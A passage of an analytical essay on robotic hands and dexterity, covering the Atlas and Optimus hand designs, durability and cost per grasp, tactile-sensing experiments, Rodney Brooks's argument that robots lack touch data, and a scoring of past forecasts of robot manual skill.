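where μ is the coefficient of friction between the tendon and its guide. With μ at 0.1 and bends that add up to 270 degrees, the tendon loses about 38% of its pull. The loss changes as the wrist moves and the tendon wears, so motor current becomes a poor guide to how hard the fingertip is pressing. Tendons can also stretch or fray, and a technician who replaces one has to thread it through the hand and reset its tension.

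Motors in the joints avoid these losses and are easier for a technician to reach. But they put weight, heat and small gears in the part of the robot that most often hits things. Some designers combine the two approaches. The Xynova Flex 2 uses strong motors behind the hand to pull tendons, and small direct-drive motors in the palm.

### The four-finger Atlas hand

In October 2026 Boston Dynamics presented an Atlas hand with three fingers and a thumb. It has 13 degrees of freedom, four in the thumb and three in each finger. The previous gripper had two fingers, a thumb and seven degrees of freedom. According to heise online's *Three-finger gripper*, that earlier gripper could do much of what a five-fingered hand can because its thumb could swivel.

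Фокин (2026) reports in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца* that the new hand can turn an object, catch it when it slips, and hold a drill while pressing its button. The hand is slightly larger than an average human hand, and its fingers spread wider. The motors sit in the joints as replaceable modules, which should make the hand easier to repair and mass-produce.

The most obvious omission is the little finger. Boston Dynamics' engineers tried simulations and 3D-printed models, then fastened their own little fingers to their ring fingers for a day to see what they could no longer do. They concluded that a fifth finger was not worth three more actuators. A fastened little finger can still add force to a grip, so the experiment tested the loss of independent movement but not the loss of strength. The experiment is still a reasonable argument for leaving the finger out, because people control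 their fingers far better than any current robot control policy does and would be more likely than a robot to be hindered by losing one.

*드릴로 구멍 뚫고 너트 조이고… 현대차 '아틀라스' 손의 진화* (파이낸셜뉴스, 2026), a Korean newspaper article, adds that another finger would have increased power consumption, cost and maintenance. According to Губайловский in *Компания Boston Dynamics показала новую конструкцию руки робота-гуманоида*, the designers also accepted a smaller grip to make the hand simpler and more reliable.

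Alberto Rodriguez, who directs work on robot behaviour at Boston Dynamics, called hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in an interview with IEEE Spectrum. He said designers always give something up, and that many current designs give up reliability and ease of manufacture. Lee (2026), in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*, also quotes the magazine's harsher view that fitting everything into the shape of a human hand makes the hand very fragile or very expensive, and that such hands are for now good only for research and demonstrations.

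Rodriguez has an obvious interest in this argument, since his company has just left a finger out of its design. The right trade-off may depend on the job. Three fingers might be enough in a factory, but Figure and other companies that want to put humanoids in homes believe the robots need more, according to Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*.

A Boston Dynamics video shows Atlas fitting a bit into a drill, boring a hole in wood and turning a nut onto a bolt with its fingertips. These are hard tasks for a robot hand, but the video doesn't show how often Atlas succeeds at them. The company trains the hand by reinforcement learning in simulation and has begun transferring the resulting policies to the physical hand. It also says the hand can withstand the repeated impacts of industrial work, but doesn't say how many cycles it can survive.

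### Tesla's move to the forearm

Tesla began with motors in the hand. The Optimus hand it showed in 2022 had 11 degrees of freedom but only six motors, so some joints could not move independently. Tesla made the fingers hard to backdrive so the robot could carry things with its hand motors off.

In late 2024 Tesla showed a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, plus three in the wrist and forearm. The finger motors, now in the forearm, moved the fingers by pulling tendons. The robot caught tennis balls in a video, though a person controlled it remotely.

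| Hand | Fingers, counting the thumb | Degrees of freedom in the hand | Place of the finger motors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus, 2022 | 5 | 11, with 6 motors | Hand |
| Optimus, 2024 | 5 | 22 | Forearm |
| Atlas, 2026 | 4 | 13 | Finger joints |
| OmniHand 3 Ultra-M, 2026 | 5 | 20 | Hand |

Tesla then had trouble producing its hands. In October 2025 the technology news site The Information reported that the company had a stock of Optimus bodies without hands or forearms. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the same month that the hand and forearm made up most of the difficulty of engineering the robot. He had earlier said the next version would have 26 actuators in each arm.

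This fits Rodriguez's complaint about designs that are hard to manufacture. It is weaker evidence against tendons, because it is unclear whether the tendons, the motors or the number of parts caused the delay. A five-fingered hand with 22 small motors in its joints might have been just as hard to build.

### Chinese hands and the embroidery demonstration

More than 20 companies showed dexterous hands at a Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, according to Gasgoo. Many advertised how many degrees of freedom their hands had, but this number can be misleading. For example, one company announced a hand with 42 independent degrees of freedom and 21 actuators. Those figures are hard to reconcile, because 21 actuators can ordinarily control only 21 movements independently.

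The OmniHand 3 Ultra-M is among the more capable Chinese designs. It has 20 active (motor-controlled) degrees of freedom and a drive system without tendons. Its five fingertips have camera-based touch sensors, and its palm has more than 300 sensing points. Machine Heart's *The Toughest Dexterous Robotic Hand Yet* describes a cable-driven version in the OmniHand range, the Ultra-T.

In October 2026, a video showed a hand from this series embroidering silk. Its maker Agilink, a spin-off of the Chinese robotics company AgiBot, had asked Fu Xianghong, a master of traditional Suzhou embroidery, to train it. *Dexterous robot hand learns the delicate art of silk embroidery* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that the hand learned to split silk thread into finer strands, thread a needle, mount cloth on a frame and sew.

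It is unclear how Fu trained the hand. The glove maker MANUS (2026) describes people wearing its gloves to control a simpler OmniHand and record data, so Fu may have used something similar. There seems to be no published success rate, and it is unclear whether the hand did the embroidery autonomously. Even if a person steered it, the demonstration would be good evidence that the fingers can make very small, gentle movements.

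### Why cycles to failure matter

A hand that works in a video may still wear out too quickly to be useful. Machine Heart notes that humanoid robots often perform energetic routines without hands, because traditional dexterous hands are fragile and expensive. Xinhua's *From robotic arms to dexterous hands* (2026) describes reliability outside the lab and the show floor as the real challenge for Chinese robotic hands.

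Makers of robotic hands publish prices more often than durability figures. AGIBOT lists a basic OmniHand at $5,360, and Robotic Gizmos reported a price of $937 for the smaller Linker Hand O6 in September 2025. 1X, which makes the NEO humanoid for homes, has given one of the few durability figures. Koetsier reports in *Neo's amazing new hands* that, according to the company, the hands have been through millions of test cycles and the wrist joints have passed two million under load. Finger joints have thinner parts and may wear out sooner than wrists.

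Suppose a robot grasps something every six seconds, or 4,800 times in an eight-hour shift. The table shows how long a hand would last at that rate and what it would cost per hour of work. The lifetimes are assumptions because neither price comes with a measured lifetime.

| | 100,000 grasps | 1 million grasps | 2 million grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifts before failure | 21 | 208 | 417 |
| Cost per hour, $937 hand | $5.62 | $0.56 | $0.28 |
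| Cost per hour, $5,360 hand | $32.16 | $3.22 | $1.61 |

At the shortest lifetime, the more expensive hand costs more per hour than many factory workers earn, even without counting the rest of the robot. If it lasts a million grasps, it becomes affordable. Lifetime therefore matters as much as price, and an extra finger isn't worth adding if it makes the hand fail much sooner.

Hands with more actuators tend to fail more often. If every actuator fails at the same constant rate and the hand needs all of them, adding three to Atlas's 13 would increase breakdowns by about 23%. The increase would be smaller if most failures came from falls, or if the hand could keep working after one finger failed.

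Easy repair can make up for a hand's short life. If a $5,360 hand fails every 500,000 grasps, replacing the whole hand costs about 1.1 cents per grasp. Replacing only the failed module for $300, including labour, would cost 0.06 cents per grasp. This saving is probably the best argument for Atlas's modular joints, though Boston Dynamics' customers will also care how long each repair stops the robot.

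Dexterous work also wears out a hand faster than simple grasping does. Rotating a nut ten full turns, a sixth of a turn at a time, takes 60 finger strokes. A hand that lasts a million cycles could therefore tighten about 16,700 nuts, which would take about 35 eight-hour shifts at one nut a minute.

### Hands and grippers on the same tasks

If fingers cost so much, it matters how often a robot needs them. *DexSuite* (Houssaini, He and colleagues, 2026) compared two-finger grippers with the Allegro hand, which has 16 degrees of freedom, on the same five simulated tasks, with the same standards for success. The researchers trained five kinds of policy on 50 human demonstrations per task and tested each on 150 attempts. They ran one kind twice, once with camera images and once with the exact state of the simulated scene. The table shows the best success rate for each device.

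| Task | Gripper | Hand |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | 100% | 97% |
| Lift | 73% | 65% |
| Push | 63% | 68% |
| Pick and place | 66% | 76% |
| Stack | 16% | 9% |

The averages are almost identical: 64% for the gripper and 63% for the hand. Most of the individual differences are also small, given a standard error of about four percentage points. Every policy pushed better with the hand, but the better device for picking and placing depended on the policy.

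These results weaken the objection that a hand is too complicated to learn to control. They also give a buyer no reason to pay for a hand if the job consists of such tasks. The gripper would usually be cheaper and would have fewer parts to break.

Houssaini and colleagues tested six further tasks with hands only, because they judged that the objects' shapes ruled out a simple gripper. The best policies succeeded 89% of the time at moving a pan, 82% at hanging a mug on a rack, 50% at bringing a drill to a point and 27% at placing several fruits. They almost never succeeded at spraying graffiti and never at toasting bread, even with a more complex hand that has 22 degrees of freedom. In half of the spraying attempts that the researchers examined stage by stage, the hand failed to grasp the can properly.

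Grippers can probably do some of these tasks. Physical Intelligence's robots used them to wash a greasy pan, and *DexSuite* includes a picture of a gripper in a pan task. Grippers are most clearly limited in jobs where one hand has to do two things at once. A two-finger gripper can only open and close, so it can hold a drill or press its trigger, but not both. It also can't roll a nut between its fingertips while keeping hold of it, or get inside a space narrower than itself, such as a shirt sleeve.

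Engineers can avoid many of these limits by using a second arm, resting the object on a table or attaching the drill directly to the robot. These solutions work well in a factory with a fixed set of jobs but less well in a home, where the next object may need a different arrangement.

The poor results on tool use may also reflect the demonstrations rather than the hands. In November 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia presented GR00T 2, a robot foundation model that learned its tasks from people wearing an exoskeleton glove. The glove recorded joint positions and fingertip forces, so nobody had to teleoperate a robot. Gasgoo's *ROBOTERA Launches High-DoF Dexterous Hand, Integrates With NVIDIA GR00T 2 Ecosystem* (2026) reports that real robots with two five-fingered hands then autonomously prepared banana yogurt in 60% of attempts, scooped cereal in 80%, and struck a match and lit a lamp with it in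 75%. Two earlier models never completed any of these tasks under the same conditions.

To match the glove, the hand's maker, RobotEra, removed one degree of freedom from the thumb and linked joints in the other four fingers, but added a sideways movement in the palm. Much better training data may be worth the loss of a few independent joints. RobotEra has offered only 40 of these hands for sale, all to researchers and developers.

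## Rodney Brooks's argument that robots lack the touch data they need

Even a well-built robotic hand needs a policy to control it, and that policy has to learn from data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, published in September 2025, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that humanoid companies were collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had recently announced plans to train their robots on video of people doing tasks. Brooks thinks no amount of video will make a robot dexterous, because video doesn't record touch.

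Brooks ran a robotics group at MIT, and his companies have built robots from the Roomba vacuum cleaner to factory arms. He has a commercial interest in the question because his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and some investors have asked why it builds them when humanoids are coming.

### The argument step by step

Brooks's argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Humanoids are worth building only if they can take over people's manual work as it is, which requires manipulation as good as a person's.
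2. Human manipulation depends on a rich sense of touch and force.
3. Machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text because engineers first put the raw data into a suitable form.
4. Nobody has developed comparable ways to record, store, transmit and replay touch.
5. Training on video, or on teleoperation with very little feeling of contact, will therefore not make robots dexterous.

Speech recognition shows what Brooks means by a suitable form. Before any learning starts, a program typically cuts the sound into overlapping slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits each slice into frequency bands. Much of this processing came from telephone engineers, who had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs. Image recognition networks copy part of the structure of the visual cortex, and language models receive text already divided into word fragments from a fixed set of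 about 50,000.

Brooks's conclusion is narrower than his essay's title. When a reader suggested that robots could use infrared, ultrasound or other sensors instead of humanlike touch, Brooks replied that he objected only to relying on ordinary cameras.

The claim about what makes humanoids worth building is too strong. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation group METR, the journalist Timothy B. Lee suggests that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned machines to have bigger knobs. Changing the surroundings already substitutes for some dexterity in Amazon's warehouses. But a robot that has to work in an ordinary kitchen can't rely on such changes, so the premises about touch still matter.

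### What a human hand senses

According to the research Brooks cites, the hairless skin of a human hand contains about 17,000 receptors that respond to light touch, with about 1,000 in each fingertip. They come in four types. Merkel cells respond to gentle, steady indentation and help a person feel shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, detect faster vibrations, and Ruffini endings respond to stretching. Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure muscle length and tension, so a person also feels how hard the whole arm is pushing.

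Brooks's most vivid evidence is a pair of videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, where he has studied human touch for decades. In one, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the other, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips, and she takes about four times as long. She fails several times to pick up a match, then fumbles as she tries to turn one the right way round.

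The videos are good evidence that fingertip touch makes this task much easier, but they show only one person, and she did eventually light the match. A robotics researcher who signed his comment "Oliver" was more impressed by how quickly she adapted. She had relied on touch all her life, yet she needed only about 20 extra seconds to manage without it. He expected her to do about as well as before with practice, though the videos don't show this. She could also still feel forces through her muscles and the rest of her hand, which many robots can't.

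Another reader pointed to Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch could reach into a bag and pick out the right object by feel. His answer is fair if the goal is to match everything people do with their hands, but it also implies that a good deal of useful manipulation doesn't require touch.

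### How robot touch sensors work

Robots can already measure some of what human skin senses. *TacO* (Zorin, Si and colleagues, 2026) compared six touch sensors, and the table describes four of them.

| Sensor | How it works | What it misses | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure array | Pressing changes the electrical resistance at 384 points | Sideways force | $35 |
| Magnetic skin | Magnets in a soft material shift, and sensors measure the change in magnetic field | Fine spatial detail | $35 |
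| Camera behind a soft gel | A camera films how the gel deforms | Fast vibration | $965 |
| Contact microphone | A small disc under the fingertip picks up vibration | Steady force and its location | $27 |

Sideways force shows how close an object is to slipping. A pressure array measures how hard the finger presses but not the load that friction has to support, so the policy can't use its readings to distinguish a light glass from one about to slide out. Zorin and colleagues also found that the array's resting reading drifted and that the array took an average of 0.17 seconds to register most of a change in pressure. A dropped object falls about 15 cm in that time, although a policy could react to a smaller change sooner.

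A gel camera measures both pressure and sideways force in great detail. But one that takes 120 images a second can't track vibrations faster than 60 cycles a second, and human fingertips feel much faster ones. A contact microphone detects those, but it produces no signal while a finger holds something still. Robot designers can combine sensors to fill these gaps, but this adds wiring and leaves less room in the finger.

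Durability and coverage look like bigger obstacles than the number of sensing points. Soft gels tear, readings change when someone replaces a pad, and many hands have dense sensing only at the fingertips. The gel camera that Zorin and colleagues tested produces 76,800 pixels, far more than the 1,000 receptors in a fingertip, and they found no clear advantage for detailed sensors, although their tasks were fairly coarse.

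### The same policy with and without touch

The most direct way to find out whether robots need touch is to train the same kind of policy on the same demonstrations, with and without touch data. Funk, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Importance of Tactile Sensing for Imitation Learning*, using a robot version of Johansson's task. After training on 20 demonstrations, an arm with a gel sensor in its gripper had to strike a match it already held.

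*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (Yang, Tangri and colleagues, 2026) used pressure arrays in the $35 price range on a two-finger gripper and ran 1,000 attempts at tasks that included taking a marker out of an opaque bag. *Which Physical Tactile Cues Matter for Contact-Rich Imitation Learning?* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a gripper with a gel sensor on one finger, using tubes, pegs and a blackboard. *T-Rex* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used two five-fingered hands for tasks such as turning a page and opening a lock.

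| Task | Without touch | With touch | Attempts each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting a match | 20% | 80% | 30 |
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 22% | 82% | 60 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 22% | 72% | 60 |
| Inserting a plug | 15% | 47% | 60 |
| Placing a rigid block in a box | 60% | 60% | 25 |
| Three tasks with tubes, pegs and a blackboard | 58% | 79% | 90 |
| Six tasks with five-fingered hands (partial credit) | 42% | 65% | 96 |

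Touch clearly helps when the robot's hand hides the contact or when the task depends on force. It made no difference when the robot placed a rigid block, which a camera can see well. The large gains aren't typical of manipulation, because the researchers mostly chose tasks where they expected touch to matter.

Funk and colleagues found that a robot with cameras but no touch sensing made no contact with the striking surface in 27% of attempts, pressed too lightly in 17% and pressed too hard in 23%. Zorin and colleagues saw a similar problem when a robot had to lift a can that was either empty or full of marbles. Policies without touch tended to use the same average grip for both, while policies with touch learned a separate grip for each.

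These experiments support Brooks's view that touch matters, but not his suggestion that robots will need better touch sensing than anyone has yet built in a laboratory. Yang and colleagues got some of the largest gains with a cheap sensor that can't measure sideways force at all. Better sensors could still help. Qin and colleagues found that the most useful single signal from their gel was its sideways stretch, which raised success to 74% on its own.

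Touch also cannot replace sight. Funk and colleagues' robot lit only about 30% of matches using touch alone, mostly because it made contact in the wrong place. *Blind Dexterous Grasping via Real2Sim2Real Tactile Policy Learning* (2026) reports that a real robot hand failed in 73 of 100 attempts to grasp objects without a camera.

### How far cameras can make up the difference

Yang and colleagues also found that a camera on the robot's wrist can replace part of what touch sensors provide, but not all of it. The whiteboard, plug and bag results in the table come from robots with other cameras but none on the wrist. Adding a wrist camera to a policy without touch raised success to 50% for the bag, 33% for the plug and 47% for the whiteboard. Policies with touch but no wrist camera did better on all three tasks, though the difference for the plug could be chance. Adding touch to policies that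 had the wrist camera raised success by a further 17 to 22 percentage points.

More demonstrations also narrow the gap. With 70 demonstrations, Funk and colleagues' camera-only policies succeeded almost as often as policies with touch had with 20. A company that can collect demonstrations cheaply might therefore skip the sensors. But the gap remained when the researchers changed the matches or the striking surface, and it was clearest with the new surface. Skills learned without touch may therefore be harder to transfer to new conditions, which matters more for household robots than a lower success rate on a practised task. The camera-only policies had only a wrist camera, so a robot with more views might have done better.

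A policy can also benefit from touch during training and then work without it. Funk and colleagues randomly hid the touch signal half the time in training, and the resulting policy lit 40% of matches using its camera alone, twice the rate of a policy trained without touch. *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026) describes a robot that predicts touch signals from its camera images and recovers much of the benefit of real sensors. The images may already contain clues about contact that ordinary training doesn't exploit. But using these clues can depend on the camera view. In *Distilling Touch into Vision-Only Policies for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026), a camera-only policy that had learned from touch inserted a tube in 92% of simulated attempts, but in only 58% when the view changed.

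Simulation can also supply the forces missing from video. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation Using Contact Wrench Guidance From Human Demonstration* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of how people's hands and the objects they handled moved, without force measurements. Simulated robot hands practised until they could make the objects move the same way, and the simulator's physics determined which forces would work. The method succeeded on 82% of 1,831 simulated tasks, and some of the policies also worked on a real robot.

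This is a strong reply to the argument that robots can't learn dexterity from video because video doesn't record force. But it isn't conclusive. An attempt counted as a success if the object stayed within 15 cm and 40 degrees of its intended path, which is far too loose for inserting a key or a plug. The method also inherits the simulator's errors in modeling friction and soft materials, which are largest in the tasks where touch matters most.

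Physical Intelligence's success on Holson's tasks with only cameras and simple grippers is the best practical counterexample to Brooks's argument, though none of those tasks required finding something out of sight. Figure no longer relies on cameras alone, and its Helix 02 policy also uses touch.

### Turning touch into useful input

Brooks is right that collecting touch data and feeding it to a network isn't enough. When Niu and colleagues simply added touch signals to Physical Intelligence's π0.5, its average score on 12 tasks fell from 17% to 6%. *Visuo-tactile Diffusion Policy for Robotic Manipulation with Auxiliary Tactile Dynamics Prediction* (2026) reports that success fell from 43% with cameras alone to 34% when the researchers added touch, then rose to 59% when they also trained the network to predict how the contact would change.

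Some policies with touch sensors hardly use them. *TacInno* (2026) replaced the touch signal with a fixed image of no contact while the robot tried to lift a can. One existing policy's success rate fell only from 81% to 77%, while the new TacInno policy's fell from 88% to zero. The larger drop shows that the TacInno policy depends on touch, but not that the task requires it. In *FELT* (2026), policies that lost their touch signal did worse on three of four tasks than policies that had never had one, so blanking a sensor overstates how much it helps.

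Good processing doesn't seem to need a long tradition like the one behind telephones, however. A gel camera turns touch into pictures, so researchers can use existing image-processing tools. Yang and colleagues took a similar approach with pressure arrays, processing the readings with a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. This doesn't always work, and in one of Zorin and colleagues' tests, treating a pressure array's readings as an image cut the success rate from 85% to about 50%.

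General-purpose AI models may further reduce the need for specialised processing. In *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision-Tactile-Language-Action Models*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated gripper directly, with no extra training on robot data. The model inserted a tube into a hole in 31% of 100 attempts without touch and 99% with it. When the tube got stuck, the model used the touch signal to work out which way to tilt or shift it. The researchers prepared the input, which included measurements of how the gel had deformed and written advice that the model had drawn from 40 demonstrations, but this was the work of one project rather than decades of engineering.

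One of Brooks's readers objected more generally that robots might learn dexterity from video, just as language models mastered language from text. Sceptics had argued that text alone wouldn't be enough, because words refer to things a machine has never experienced. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because text contains the words a language model has to produce, while video doesn't contain the forces a robot has to apply. Kim and colleagues' robot, for example, rarely succeeded without the contact labels that people added to its training data.

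Niu and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much each kind of data contributes. They pretrained a policy on 22,889 hours of first-person human video, then trained it on 100 hours of robot data that included touch, and finally on about 100 demonstrations of each task. The table shows average scores on six tasks when they left out one or both of the first two stages.

| | No robot touch data | 100 hours of robot touch data |
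|---|---|---|
| No human video | 18% | 34% |
| Human video | 45% | 65% |

Video therefore helped more than Brooks's argument would suggest, even on tasks chosen to require touch. But the touch data added another 20 points, even though the policy was trained on more than 200 hours of video for each hour of touch data. Not all of that gain comes from touch, because the second stage also taught the policy how the robot moves. The practical lesson for a company like Figure or Tesla is to add some touch data rather than abandon video.

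The T-Rex policy's design fits another suggestion in Brooks's essay, that people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go. One part of the network plans the next 16 actions from camera images, and a faster part revises them four times using touch. Without the faster updates, the average score fell from 65% to 60%.

### Bodies or controllers

Brooks's essay is part of a wider dispute about why humanoids aren't yet very useful. Cotra asks whether they have bad bodies or bad brains, and leans towards brains. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, agrees that hardware is not the bottleneck. Lee thinks current bodies fall short too, because of their hands and because they cost too much to run and repair.

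Teleoperation can partly test whether a robot is limited by its body or its control. If a policy fails at a task that a person can do by controlling the same robot, the problem is control, not the body. Binder points out that people have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and have since built structures underwater and performed surgery through machines.

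Yang and colleagues' records allow a rough version of this test. People controlling the arm to record demonstrations succeeded in 87% of recorded attempts at inserting the plug and 95% at wiping the whiteboard. The best policies, using the same arm and gripper, succeeded in 50% and 72%. The comparison isn't exact, since the people could watch with their own eyes and the starting positions may have differed. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that better control would help a lot even without a better gripper.

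An operator's failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be the robot's body or the difficulty of controlling it. Holson's preference for a simple gripper over a many-jointed hand, for example, doesn't show what the hand could have done under a better controller. Physical Intelligence's robots eventually plugged in a cable faster than any of their operators had, so an operator's best performance isn't the limit of what a robot can do.

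Successful teleoperation can also mislead, and this matters more for Brooks's argument. An operator who can't feel what the robot is touching has still spent a lifetime touching things, so she can see a cable bend and know roughly how hard the robot is pushing it. Her success shows that a controller can perform the task without touch, but not that it could have learned the task without touch. In the match experiment, the demonstrators guided the arm by hand so they could feel the match against the striking surface. Funk and colleagues say this was crucial for recording successful demonstrations.

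The same problem affects Binder's other example, amputees who farm and weld with split hooks, which are two rigid fingers worked by a cable. He gives no figures for how fast these amputees work or which jobs they can't do. The hook has no sense of touch, but its user can feel the pull of the cable through the harness and often has another hand. Hooks are good evidence that a very simple hand can do a lot under good control, but weaker evidence that a robot could learn the same work from video.

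Teleoperation also provides little evidence of durability, because an operator may need the machine for only a few hours. Lee imagines a humanoid that has to return to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out. It wouldn't be worth buying, even if an operator could steer it perfectly on the first day.

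## Past and current forecasts of robotic dexterity

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work a man can do". In 1985 no robot could clear a table. Later forecasters have made narrower claims about robots' manual skills, and the deadlines for some of them have passed.

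| Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Simon: machines can do any work a person can | 1985 | Missed |
| 2016 | AI researchers: 50% chance that robots can fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothing store employee | Early 2022 | Missed |
| 2016 | AI researchers: 50% chance that robots can build any LEGO set from its instructions | Late 2024 | Apparently missed |
| January 2018 | Brooks: no lab demonstration before 2025 of a robot that carries a package from a vehicle into a house | 2025 | Right |
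| January 2018 | Brooks: no lab demonstration before 2026 of a robot that can get around almost any US home | 2026 | Right |
| January 2018 | Brooks: no robot before 2028 that gives elderly people several kinds of physical help | 2028 | Brooks declared it right in August 2026 |
| January 2018 | Brooks: dexterous hands generally available no earlier than 2030, and by 2040 | 2030 and 2040 | Open |
| August 2021 | Musk: a prototype of Optimus in 2022 | 2022 | Met |
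| April 2025 | Musk: thousands of Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories | End of 2025 | Missed |
| September 2025 | Holson: a humanoid gets through a door with a round knob by December | December 2025 | Met in October |

If an event happens later than the date the AI researchers gave, their forecast wasn't necessarily wrong. Each date marks a 50% chance that the event has happened by then, so about half of such events should come later.

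Musk's record on Optimus is mixed. Tesla showed a prototype in 2022, as he had said it probably would. But in January 2026, after the deadline for thousands of working robots had passed, he said Optimus was still in research and development and Tesla's factories weren't using it in any material way. His record on driverless taxis is similar. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that in October 2025 Musk promised 500 of them in Austin by the end of the year, and that by November the target had fallen to about 60.

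### What AI researchers expected

The best-documented forecasts come from surveys led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the first survey, which 352 machine learning researchers answered in 2016. Each researcher saw only a few of the 32 tasks, so the laundry forecast comes from 30 people and the LEGO forecast from 35.

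*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a follow-up survey that another team ran in 2019. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) covers two larger surveys, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023.

| Survey | Folding laundry | Building any LEGO set |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 50% chance within 5.6 years | 50% chance within 8.4 years |
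| 2019 | 55% chance within 10 years (16 people) | 58% chance within 10 years (22 people) |
| 2022 | No significant difference from 2023 | No significant difference from 2023 |
| 2023 | At least a 50% chance within 10 years | At least a 50% chance within 10 years |

The 2019 row isn't strictly comparable with the others. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out that the 2019 team reworded many questions, and wording strongly affects the answers in these surveys. In each of Grace's surveys, half the respondents said how many years it would take to reach a given probability, and the other half gave the probability for a given number of years. The two forms are logically equivalent, but the second produces later dates. In 2023, the 50% date for machines that outperform people at every task was 17 years away with the first form and 34 with the second.

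In 2016, researchers expected an even chance that robots could do laundry in under six years. In 2023, they still placed that point somewhere in the following ten years. Laundry was one of 15 tasks, out of the 18 that Grace and colleagues could compare with 2016, for which forecasts had moved later.

ChatGPT appeared between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the forecast date for a 50% chance that machines outperform people at everything moved 13 years closer, from 2060 to 2047. Among respondents who gave years, the laundry date moved only about 0.7 years closer and the LEGO date about 0.4 years further away, both well within the noise. Researchers apparently didn't take progress in language models as evidence that robots would become dexterous sooner.

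The researchers also expected some manual tasks to take longer to automate than others. They gave only six of 39 tasks a less than even chance of being achieved within ten years. One of the six was installing the electrical wiring in a new house, which Grace and colleagues added in 2023.

### How accurate the 2016 survey was

Rethink Priorities' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* checked all 32 tasks in February 2023. It used the Brier score, which is the average of

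(p − o)²

where p is the probability a forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. If they had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, they would have scored 0.26, and if they had expected everything 1.5 times sooner, 0.29. So they had no general tendency to be too early or too late.

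The analysis found that text generation and coding had advanced faster than the researchers expected, while robotics and game playing had advanced more slowly. But the evidence on robotics was thin, because the survey had only three physical tasks: laundry, LEGO and a five-kilometre race for two-legged robots. By Rethink Priorities' method of rounding down, the researchers had given these tasks a 50%, 10% and 10% chance, respectively, of being achieved by the time of the check. Those chances add up to 0.7 expected successes, so the fact that there were none hardly shows that the forecasts were wrong.

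The forecasts look worse now. Respondents who gave years had given robots a 90% chance of doing the laundry task by mid-2026 and a 50% chance of doing the LEGO task, and neither seems to have happened. If the forecasts were well calibrated and the tasks independent, robots would miss both only 5% of the time. Laundry alone would add 0.81 to the sum of squared errors, compared with 0.25 for a 50% forecast. This is better evidence that researchers were too optimistic about manual tasks, though probably fewer than 20 people answered each question in this form.

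### Brooks's scorecard

Brooks published his predictions on 1 January 2018 and has reviewed them every year since. Most take the form "no earlier than" a certain year. Such a forecast is wrong only if the event happens before that year, so it counts as right even if the event never happens. If two people predicted household robots "no earlier than 2028", they would get the same score even if one expected them in 2029 and the other in 2100.

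His dates are a better test, and by his own account they often weren't close. In January 2026 he wrote that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers in 2018 had thought him very pessimistic. He had hoped that by then some laboratory would have demonstrated a robot delivering a package from a van to the inside of a house, but he had seen nothing like it.

In August 2026, Brooks settled two more forecasts about 18 months early in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. One concerned robots that help elderly people get out of bed, wash and use the toilet, and the other concerned deployed robots for package delivery. He had seen no demonstration of a robot reliably doing even one of the care tasks, so he concluded that nobody would deploy one that does several of them before 2028. Settling the forecasts early seems reasonable, because a product needs time after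 its first convincing demonstration, although Brooks was judging his own predictions.

His forecast for hands is still open. In January he noted that suction grippers had become much better at picking items from jumbled piles, but that progress with jointed hands had been very slow and learning methods had failed to speed it up. This was a fair description of hands in commercial use, but it now looks too harsh for research, given the hand that turned a small cube with 99% reliability and the gloves used to teach robots to strike a match.

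In 2025, Brooks made a further forecast in *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, writing that deployable dexterity "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". If he still hopes for generally available dexterous hands by 2040, that leaves a window of about four years. But "pathetic" is too vague a word to settle a dispute over whether the forecast came true. Brooks later wrote that deployed dexterity might improve markedly by then and still deserve the word.

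### How the verdict depends on the definition

The accuracy of the laundry forecast depends on what counts as folding laundry. If it means folding towels reliably at any speed, the Berkeley robot did it in 2010, six years before the survey. If it means folding T-shirts and shorts reliably in a familiar place, Physical Intelligence's robots did it in 2025, about three years after the researchers' median date. The survey required a robot to fold as well and as fast as the median clothing store employee, and robots still fail that standard, mostly because they are too slow. Even at Dyna's rate of 40 shirts an hour, each shirt takes a minute and a half.

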